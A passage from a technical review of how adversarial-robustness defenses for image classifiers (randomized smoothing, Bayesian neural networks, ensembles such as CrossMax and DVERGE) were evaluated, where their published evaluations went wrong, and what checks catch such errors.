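Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, as *RRISE* (2026) points out, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Denoising in many steps is even slower. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with DensePure, an earlier diffusion method, using 10,000 copies. Their own network needs one pass per copy, and they report that it uses 1/85 of the computation of diffusion-based methods on average.

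*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then converts the predictions into radii using conformal calibration, a statistical method based on held-out examples. Conformal guarantees ordinarily hold for a stated share of inputs that resemble those examples, whereas the sampling procedure limits the error on each image separately. An auditor should therefore ask which inputs the stated probability covers, and whether it still holds for images an attacker has chosen.

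### Rounding and random numbers

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The rounded sum of an image and its noise can reveal information about the original image that an exact sum would not. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes simple ways to build models that pass the standard certification for chosen images despite nearby adversarial examples. It also gives a sound version of the procedure that requires negligible extra computation. Since these models were built to exploit rounding, the risk is greatest when the evaluator certifies a model from an untrusted source.

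*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits rounding errors to attack several kinds of certified classifier. It proposes interval arithmetic as a remedy, which tracks the range of values each rounded number could represent, and demonstrates it for linear models and exact certification methods. For randomized smoothing, it leaves open how the attack's success relates to the error rate $\alpha$ that the certificate already allows.

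The proof also assumes independent draws from a true Gaussian distribution. A faulty random-number generator therefore voids the certificate, just as fixed noise does. A generator whose output the attacker can predict also voids it, because the attacker could then look for a perturbation that fools those particular noisy copies.

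## Testing Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ and uses the data $D$ to turn it into a posterior, $p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$, which favours weights that fit the data. To classify an image, the network draws $m$ sets of weights from the posterior and averages the class probabilities:

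$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(y\mid x,w_i),\qquad w_i\sim p(w\mid D)$$

People usually build Bayesian neural networks to measure uncertainty, since the sampled networks should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian neural network is also a randomized ensemble, and several papers have claimed that it resists adversarial examples without adversarial training.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. The common approximations are:

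- *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and records samples along its path. The samples approach the true posterior if the simulation runs long enough, but in practice the method is limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.
- *Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior.
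- *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random units during training and continues to do so while classifying.

### Why averaging might cancel the gradient

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect these networks to be robust. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and this part is called the data manifold. In MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so a network learns nothing about bright corners during training. One network may treat a bright corner as evidence for a 3 and another as evidence against it. An attacker can exploit either network alone, but the two effects cancel when the networks' predictions are averaged.

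The general argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and unlimited width, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Any gradient that remains must point away from the manifold at right angles.
2. For each such network, another one exists that gives the same outputs on the manifold and has the opposite gradient at the image under attack.
3. Both fit the data equally well, so a prior that favours neither gives them the same posterior probability, and the average gradient is zero.

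The third step has a gap. Finding an opposite partner for each network doesn't show that the two groups have equal total probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it by another route. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average output is a weighted sum over the training images $x_i$:

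$$\mu(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two images are. For a fully connected network, it depends on $x$ only through the dot products $x\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x_i$. If the data manifold is a flat subspace through the origin, moving $x$ a distance $t$ at right angles to it adds $t^2$ to $x\cdot x$ and leaves every $x\cdot x_i$ unchanged. So $\mu$ depends on $t$ only through $t^2$, and its slope at $t=0$ is zero.

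This proof requires an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior and a flat manifold, though Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved manifolds. They measured the effect in a small regression problem whose data lay on a line in the plane. The average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 for an HMC network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size.

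### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A function can have zero slope at an image and still change a great deal farther away. Suppose that at distance $t$ from the image in some direction, the correct class's lead over its rivals is $1-4(t/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The slope is zero at the image, but the lead falls to zero at $t=\varepsilon/2$ and to −3 at $t=\varepsilon$. PGD's random starting point normally lies off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't apply and the slope is no longer zero.

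With some kernels, such as the squared exponential, moving away from the subspace shrinks the output toward zero without changing its sign. An idealized classifier with such a kernel could be robust in these directions, but the vanishing gradient alone doesn't prove that it is.

The image classification tests by Carbone and colleagues show signs of gradient masking. The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, with an ε of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They compared PGD with FGSM, which takes a single gradient-sign step of size ε, and with a random attack that adds or subtracts ε at every pixel. Each attack ran on 500 images.

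| Data and inference method | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random noise and the one-step attack each did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues read this as confirmation that the gradients vanish. It does confirm that the gradient attacks failed, but the scores under those attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness, since even random noise caused errors that the attacks did not.

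A February 2024 version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues has more modest figures. On MNIST at the same budget, 15 steps of PGD left accuracy at 86.4% for an HMC network, 50.8% for a variational one and 33.4% for an ordinary one. They also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at nearby points, and found it less effective on Bayesian networks. But ZOO isn't much of an independent check, because if the averaged output is flat around an image, estimating its slope from outputs gives zero as well. A transfer or decision-based attack would have been more informative.

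### Errors in the earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several of these claims and found the same mistake in all of it. Standard attack software is designed to take raw class scores and apply the softmax itself, but a Bayesian neural network already outputs averaged probabilities, so the software applied a second softmax. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and keeps the loss between 1.46 and 2.46.

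The code by Carbone and colleagues had two further problems. It averaged the gradients of the separate losses, although the classifier averages the networks' predictions. The networks also produced such large raw scores that the computation overflowed and returned a zero gradient for many images. At least some of the vanishing gradients in those experiments therefore came from computer arithmetic rather than Bayesian averaging. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while building each perturbation, then tested the perturbation on the original network.

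Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their attack took its gradient from a single random network. It also used a step size of at least 10,000, although the whole budget was 0.3 or less, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its allowed range.

The corrected attack targets the averaged prediction. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under PGD before and after the corrections.

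| Network | Before | ε before | After | ε after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues, HMC | 97.0% | 0.1 | 2.19% | 0.3 |
| Carbone and colleagues, variational | 93.8% | 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11.38% | 0.16 | 4.22% | 0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.64% | 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.3 |

The new test tripled the perturbation budget, so the first two rows don't show how much of the collapse came from fixing the code. The last two rows give a like-for-like comparison, and they show that the network by Zhang and colleagues had little robustness on this test to begin with.

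Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported 73% to 79% accuracy for Bayesian networks on German traffic signs under PGD, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary network. But they made all the adversarial examples on the ordinary network and transferred them to the Bayesian ones, so these figures don't show that Bayesian networks resist attacks aimed at them. A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would have been a useful control, because it would probably have resisted some of those examples too. On a two-class set of satellite images, the transferred examples alone reduced the Bayesian networks' accuracy to between 21% and 28%.

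### A direct comparison with ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, two forms of variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. One of the variational methods, function-space variational inference (FSVI), works with distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attack ran 40 steps of PGD with 10 weight samples per step, and the evaluation averaged predictions over 100 samples.

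On MNIST with an ε of 0.3, small convolutional networks kept 0.5% to 0.7% accuracy with the four Bayesian methods, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST with an ε of 0.1, the Bayesian networks kept 5.4% to 6.7% and the ordinary network kept 8.0%. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, larger networks kept 4.2% to 5.3% with the Bayesian methods, compared with 4.7% for the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues didn't try to reduce these accuracies to zero, though they believe this is possible.

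They also found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller budgets, although accuracy at those budgets varied considerably with the random seed and training settings. These results are better evidence against the original claims than those at the tripled budget. The remaining uncertainty concerns HMC, which they could run only on a network with about 100,000 weights. They don't dispute the theorem, which describes a limit that no practical network reaches.

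### Rejecting inputs by uncertainty

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were uncertain about the inputs that fool it, because the system could then reject them. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, which has two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]+I(y;w)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second measures how much they disagree. Smith and Gal (2018) reported that disagreement in particular helps to detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the code, besides applying softmax twice, left the normalization layers in training mode. Those layers use statistics of the whole batch, and each batch contained only clean, only adversarial or only noisy images, so the statistics could reveal which kind it was. The code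 also clipped the noisy comparison images from a 0–255 scale to 0–1, which made them nearly identical to one another. After these errors were corrected, the detector was no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to attack such a detector. It spends 40 steps making the network predict a wrong class, then 40 more reducing the entropy, all within the original budget. The second stage often added little, because attacking the label alone tends to produce a wrong prediction that is already more confident than the network's predictions on many clean images.

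They also tested whether the network could reject images from the wrong dataset, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. In this attack, they changed only the clothing images to try to make the network more certain about them.

Both tests used equal numbers of ordinary digits and inputs that the system should reject. The score is accuracy on the accepted inputs, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, so random rejection scores about 50%. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% and 87.5% as the worst and best possible scores, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The change is not linear, because each rejection also reduces the number of inputs over which accuracy is calculated, so the limits are closer to 15% and 85%.

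| Inference method | Adversarial digits, PGD+ | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| FSVI | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

Under attack, FSVI gets almost exactly the worst possible score, rejecting nearly all the ordinary digits before any of the clothing. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images, all three methods tested fell to about 15%. HMC held up better, scoring 60.2% on adversarial digits. That is still above random rejection, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the result in saying that every method failed. On Fashion-MNIST, however, HMC scored 41.3% under PGD+.

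Feng and colleagues say that the attack on foreign images makes the network reject ordinary ones. This is true if the system always rejects a fixed share of its inputs, for example by sending the most uncertain tenth to a person. If the system instead uses a fixed entropy threshold, it would accept the ordinary images as before, and the harm would be that it also accepts the foreign ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked ordinary images directly, raising the network's uncertainty about those it classified correctly, which can trigger rejection under either rule. Their attack requires the correct labels.

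### Bayesian networks with adversarial training

*Adv-BNN* reports that a plain Bayesian network "has no defense functionality" and adds adversarial training. Each weight has a trainable mean and standard deviation, and training fits them to adversarial examples while a penalty keeps the weight distribution close to the prior. At an ε of 0.035, the paper reports 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the figures are 37.6% and 27.4%.

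Under the paper's own attack, which used one weight sample per step, accuracy hardly changed between 20 and 1,000 steps, so the attack seemed to have converged. *Comment on Adv-BNN*, by Roland Zimmermann, reproduced the 37.6% accuracy on STL-10, then reduced it to 30.3% by averaging the gradient over several weight samples. He also retuned the ordinary network's adversarial training, which raised its accuracy under attack to 30.6%. So about 7 points of the published 10-point gain came from the weak attack and the other 3 from the weak baseline.

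Zimmermann's comparison isn't entirely fair to the Bayesian network, which had 59.9% clean accuracy while the retuned baseline had 53.9%. A baseline with equal clean accuracy might have been less robust. When he also used the averaged attack during training, the Bayesian network reached 31.2% under attack with 53.2% clean accuracy. At an ε of 0.07, it reached 13.4%, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network. He cautions that gains this small may come from the choice of training settings. He didn't retest CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset because of problems in the published code.

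According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and colleagues (2022) later observed that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse, so that its samples are nearly identical networks, and added a term to the training objective to prevent this. Feng and colleagues object that both methods replace the training data with adversarial examples and so no longer approximate the original posterior. The objection matters to someone who relies on the uncertainty estimates, but it is irrelevant to whether the classifier is robust.

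*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) compares its training methods with standard adversarial training and uses both PGD+ and an attack on the entropy, but its only image dataset is MNIST. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies FGSM separately to each of 100 sampled networks, using a tabular dataset of breast cancer measurements. A perturbation that fools one sampled network may not fool the average, and FGSM, as a one-step attack, can miss perturbations that would fool the average. These results may help to compare the priors, but they don't measure the robustness of the averaged classifier.

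### Checks to run

The recommendations by Feng and colleagues, together with the failures above, suggest the following procedure:

1. Compute the attack's loss on an image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty. It should be close to 0. With ten classes, a value near 1.46 reveals a double softmax.
2. Fix the normalization layers, but leave dropout and weight sampling switched on.
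3. Count the images whose gradient is exactly zero. If there are many, scale down the raw scores while building the perturbation and test it on the unmodified network.
4. Run PGD from a random start on the averaged prediction, with about 10 new weight samples per step.
5. Check for the usual symptoms of gradient masking, and compare PGD with random signs too. If any symptom appears or random signs do better, build the attack on a few fixed weight samples, or on one network with the posterior's mean weights, and transfer the result.
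6. Use an ordinary network with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy as the baseline. Test both at the same budget and tune both equally, with adversarial training for both or for neither.
7. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, choose the threshold on clean data before the attack. Then attack the label and the uncertainty together, and report how many wrong answers the system accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

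## Attacking several weak defenses combined

The argument for combining weak defenses assumes that they fail on unrelated inputs and that the attacker chose the attacks without regard to the combination. Under these assumptions, three defenses that each stop half of all attacks would together let through only one attack in eight, and ten such defenses would let through about one in a thousand.

Different defenses often fail on the same attacks. If three defenses all fail on the same half of the attacks, combining them is no better than using one. Training them separately doesn't prevent this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* that transferred adversarial examples can seriously harm even an ensemble of independently trained networks.

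The second assumption matters more. If each new perturbation had an independent one-in-eight chance of getting past all three defenses, an attacker with ten tries would succeed 74% of the time. An optimizer does better than guessing because it can follow the gradients of all three defenses at once. Let $A_j$ be the set of allowed perturbations that fool defense $j$. The attacker needs only one point in $A_1\cap A_2\cap A_3$, and one can infer very little about whether this set is empty from the success rates of separate attacks.

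A simple geometric model gives a better idea of what combining can achieve. Suppose each defense fails once the perturbation reaches a distance $d$ along that defense's own direction. If every pair of directions has a cosine of $\rho$, the shortest perturbation that fools all $n$ defenses has length

$$\|\delta\|_2=d\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With three directions at right angles, this is $1.73d$, so the attacker needs a perturbation 73% longer to fool three completely unrelated defenses. If $\rho=0.5$, the increase is only 22%. A joint attack becomes very difficult only when the directions conflict, so that fooling one defense makes another harder to fool. Training ensemble members to differ is meant to create such conflicts.

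### Three combinations from 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked two defenses designed as combinations and a third that they assembled from unrelated detectors. Their attacks extend C&W, which minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot J(F(x'),y)$$

where $J$ is a penalty that shrinks as the network $F$ approaches the output the attacker wants, and $c$ sets its weight. They drew 100 test images at random for each dataset and attacked those that the network classified correctly. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

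| Combination | Dataset | Images fooled | Distortion | Distortion without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 100% | 4.76 | 1.38 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.601 | 0.214 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 100% | 2.50 | 1.38 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | no rate given | 0.18 | 0.11 |

He et al. call all of these distortions small, which is true on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 distortion of length 0.601, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than 3 levels out of 255. An MNIST distortion of length 4.76, spread the same way, changes every pixel by 17% of the brightness range, which a person would easily notice.

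*Feature squeezing*, by Xu, Evans and Qi, runs the network on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. Colour reduction should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. The detector rejects the image if any two of the three sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. It was right 99.74% of the time against attacks not designed to evade the defense.

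The joint attack ran two copies of the network in parallel, one on the altered image and one on its smoothed version, and followed both gradients. Colour reduction has no usable gradient, so He and colleagues ignored it in that step but included it when they computed the detector's score. They kept only perturbations that fooled the network and kept the score below the detector's threshold. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unaltered images, so the adversarial images looked more normal by the detector's measure.

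Colour reduction accounted for most of the extra distortion on MNIST. Fooling it alone required a distortion of 3.86, and fooling the full combination required 23% more. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 0.945 for colour reduction alone but 0.601 for the combination that includes it. Adding a component shouldn't make a defense easier to fool, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably found perturbations much larger than necessary.

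*The specialists ensemble*, by Abbasi and Gagné, has one generalist network that classifies all ten digits and 20 specialists that each classify only some of them. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that networks most often mistake it for under attack, and another covers the rest. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit predict that digit, it is the answer; otherwise all the networks vote. The system can reject an image when too few networks support the winning digit.

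He et al. chose a random wrong digit for each image and added up the penalties of the generalist and all the specialists whose classes included that digit. For every image, these networks all ended up choosing the wrong digit. They report that this took 81% more distortion than fooling a single network. Their baseline appears to be the 1.38 from the squeezing tests, where any wrong digit counted as a success, so part of the increase probably comes from aiming at a particular digit.

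*The three detectors* all try to recognize adversarial images. One is a classifier trained on clean and attacked images, the second does the same with a network's internal features, and the third checks whether the features of the last hidden layer are unusual. The combination rejects an image if any detector objects. Let $D_j(x)$ be positive when detector $j$ objects, and let $D(x)=\max_j D_j(x)$. He and colleagues added an extra class, "adversarial", to the network's $N$ ordinary ones and gave it the score

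$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_{i\le N}F(x)_i$$

This score is the highest whenever a detector flags the image, provided the top ordinary score is positive. Any image that the new network $G$ puts in a wrong ordinary class has therefore passed all three detectors, and a standard attack on $G$ can find such an image.

They also made adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Examples made against the first detector got past the second 43% of the time and the third 96% of the time. Examples made against the third got past the first only 21% of the time and the second only 18%. He and colleagues attribute the combination's weakness to this transfer. But the third detector may miss most attacks, which would also explain the 96% rate. The low rates are more instructive, because a joint attack succeeded with little extra distortion even though some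 single-detector attacks transferred badly.

### Building the joint attack

The attacker's loss must cover every component that can affect the decision. Let $m_j$ be the correct class's score minus the highest other class's score in member $j$, which is negative when that member is wrong. The attacker can minimize the sum of the $m_j$, or minimize the largest $m_j$, which targets the member currently furthest from misclassifying the input.

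Minimizing the sum can waste steps pushing $m_1$ from −5 to −50 while $m_2$ stays at 1. The maximum avoids this, but it uses the gradient of only one member at a time, and a step against that member can undo progress against another. A third option is to clip each $m_j$ in the sum once it is clearly negative. In tests on four jointly trained networks, *Strength in Numbers* found that the mean loss worked best, slightly ahead of attacking a random member at each step and well ahead of the maximum. Clipping made the attack weaker. Those networks average their probabilities, so the attacker didn't have to fool all of them. When a single detector can reject an image, the maximum matches the decision rule exactly and is worth trying first.

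The attacker can also average the members' raw scores or their probabilities, and the two can give different results. Suppose there are three members and two classes, and the correct class leads by 2, 2 and −10 in raw score. The average lead is −2, so the attack succeeds against averaged raw scores. But the correct class still has an average probability of 0.59, and it also wins a majority vote by two to one. Averaging raw scores avoids the flat parts of the softmax, but the final test has to combine the members' outputs the way the defense does.

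When the defense is a majority vote, the attacker should still optimize the members' scores and count votes only when checking the result. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) instead used a greedy attack in one of its white-box tests. The defense trains a network for each of 22 input transformations and combines the networks by majority vote. The attack picks a network that still classifies the input correctly, adds a one-step perturbation against it, sets aside every network that is now wrong, and repeats with the rest.

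On CIFAR-100, this fooled the vote on 7.4% of images when the perturbation could be 5% of the image's norm, and on 71.8% at 27.5%. The published algorithm never rechecks networks it has marked as fooled, so later steps can make them correct again. Meng and colleagues still found that the ensemble's error rate under this attack was only 10% to 20% lower than the undefended network's at all but the weakest setting. They also count the attack's slowness in the defense's favour, since it takes 34 seconds per image for the largest perturbations, but a patient attacker can wait that long.

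Ensembles can slow an attack without becoming more robust. In *Strength in Numbers*, a pair of normally trained networks kept 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps of PGD, compared with 9% for one network. After 500 steps, the pair kept 2% and the single network 4%.

### *Ensemble everything everywhere*

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defense that combines almost every technique discussed so far. It reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was more than 5 points above the best leaderboard entry at the time.

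The defense shrinks each 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, scales the copies back up, and feeds all four versions together to one network. Each version also receives random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. These values are about three and six times the perturbation budget of 8/255.

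The network is a ResNet152 with a small linear classifier that makes a prediction from each intermediate layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on the final layer barely affects the predictions of earlier ones, so when the network labels an attacked image of a dog as a car, most layers still predict a dog. They concluded that the layers could correct one another. Their experiments also showed that attacking any one of the layers they tested reduced that layer's accuracy to zero. As with the 2017 detectors, weak transfer of attacks between components doesn't rule out an attack on all of them together.

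To combine the predictions, they designed a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score (or the median, when the members are equally good), and predict the class with the highest result.

This is meant to stop one badly fooled member from dominating. Suppose three members give dog and car the raw scores (0, 20), (5, 2) and (4, 2). The averages are 3 for dog and 8 for car, so the first member alone makes the ensemble predict car. After step 1 the scores are (−20, 0), (0, −3) and (0, −2), and step 2 changes nothing. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the ensemble correctly predicts dog.

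In the example, the −2 comes from the third member alone, and the 0 for dog is a member's top score minus itself, so it doesn't respond to small changes in the image. The gradient PGD uses therefore contains no information about the first two members. In the full defense with 54 layers, the gap between two classes depends on at most four layers at a time, and which layers these are can change with every step and every random draw. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this variation as an advantage of the design, but it can defeat a gradient attack without removing any adversarial examples.

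They tested the defense with AutoAttack's version for randomized models, in several cases on only 128 images. Their results already contained a warning, because the table lists both the headline accuracies and lower ones that appear to be AutoAttack's running percentage of images not yet fooled. For a smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the running percentage was 44.53%, but the reported accuracy was 64.06%. AutoAttack probably stopped at the first misclassified draw again, so many of its perturbations failed on new draws.

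*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, traced the apparent robustness to severe gradient masking caused by the randomness and the ensembling rule. Its corrected version of February 2025 reports that standard adaptive techniques reduce robust accuracy at 8/255 from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

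Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that a model is likely to be robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret, as attacks on their model did. The re-evaluation counts against this hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own paper suggests another explanation for the interpretable changes, because even attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers produced recognizable images when the perturbations were built as sums of patterns at several resolutions.

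### The attack had a bug too

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, had reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that many of its perturbations exceeded the 8/255 limit. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change grew from 8/255 to 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, and his published example reaches 83/255, which is more than ten times the limit and plainly visible.

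Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The correction raised the measured accuracy from near zero to 11% and 14%, so the defense remained far weaker than first claimed. The mistake had made the defense look weaker than it was, whereas evaluation errors usually make defenses look stronger. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every perturbation stays within the budget, and an attack that exceeds the budget can make a good defense appear ineffective.

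Three checks would catch this bug. The evaluator can save the final images and measure their distance from the original test images, using code that shares nothing with the attack. They can also look at a few of the images, which takes a minute. Finally, they can run the new attack on an adversarially trained network whose score has held up for years. If that score suddenly collapses, a bug is a more likely explanation than a better attack.

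Fort also objected that the attack targeted a demonstration version of the defense. He tested a stronger version based on all 54 layers and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half the 46.29% that the original paper reported for a ResNet152 with this kind of ensemble. His reply therefore supports the main conclusion of the re-evaluation, though not its exact numbers.

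He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Attacks at 8/255 can make some tiny images ambiguous, but two examples with restricted choices can't show how often this happens. A proper test would show people a random sample of clean and attacked images with the full list of classes. If roughly one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, that explains only a small part of the fall from 62% to 11%.

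### When combining helps

Combining does help when the members already have real robustness and training treats the whole ensemble as one model. *Strength in Numbers* compared several arrangements on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 500 steps of PGD:

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks, normal training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
| One larger network with about as many weights as two, adversarial training | 47% |
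| Two networks, each adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

The separately trained pair did no better than a single network of the same total size, so its 3-point gain may come from size alone. Training the pair together added another 5 points. In joint training, each adversarial example targets the averaged prediction, so the networks learn to compensate for each other's errors. In an ensemble of four, for example, the members kept between 24% and 44% accuracy when attacked individually, while the ensemble kept 49.7%.

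To check for masking by the softmax, the researchers changed the four-member ensemble to average raw scores and attacked it again. Accuracy was 48.7%, so masking probably explains very little of the result. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might still lower the figure, and the gain is only 5 points, so even a small drop could erase most of it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also added light adversarial training to their defense and reported 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The figures that collapsed came from the same test and CrossMax rule, so these need to be checked with a joint attack before anyone relies on them.

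Gagné, who co-designed the specialists ensemble, later accepted that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) reports that ensembles whose members' outputs together form a code for each class are more robust than ordinary ensembles. These ensembles too needed adversarial training, in a form designed for them, to improve their robustness further.

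## Testing ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool other networks trained on the same data. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to faint patterns in the images that correlate with the labels but change with a little noise. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates one of them can fool every network that relies on it.

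If the members of an ensemble relied on different patterns, a perturbation aimed at one member would leave the others correct, and their outputs could outweigh its error. Members wouldn't need to be robust individually, so the ensemble might keep much of the clean accuracy that is lost in adversarial training. Several training methods are based on this idea, but the resulting ensembles are much more robust to transferred adversarial examples than to white-box attacks on the whole ensemble.

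### Four training objectives

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train the members to disagree about which wrong classes are most plausible. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to a vector of length 1, and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix $M$. For $K$ members, the loss on one image is

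$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log F^k_y\;-\;\alpha H(\bar F)\;-\;\beta\log\det(M^\top M)$$

where $F^k_y$ is member $k$'s probability for the correct class and $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The determinant is 1 if no two members give probability to the same wrong class, and 0 if two members divide their probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct class and leaves nothing to diversify.

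With three members, ten classes and the paper's $\alpha=2$, the ideal solution gives the correct class a probability of about 59%. Each member divides the other 41% evenly among three wrong classes of its own. But the objective applies only to clean training images and doesn't control how the predictions change when an attacker alters the image.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare the members' gradients instead. If two losses rise in the same direction, one perturbation harms both members. With $g_a$ for the gradient of member $a$'s loss with respect to the image, they add a multiple of this gradient alignment loss (GAL) to the ordinary training loss:

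$$\text{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

This is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Three or more gradients can't all be exactly opposite to one another. For $N$ gradients, the largest pairwise cosine can't fall below $-1/(N-1)$, and at that limit gradients of equal length sum to zero. An attack on the average loss would then have no direction to follow at the original image, even if each member is easy to fool. The penalty therefore rewards a form of gradient masking.

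DVERGE looks for the patterns themselves. It picks two training images at random, say a ship $x_s$ and a dog $x$. For member $j$, it searches for a slightly altered ship whose features at some layer $l$ match those of the dog:

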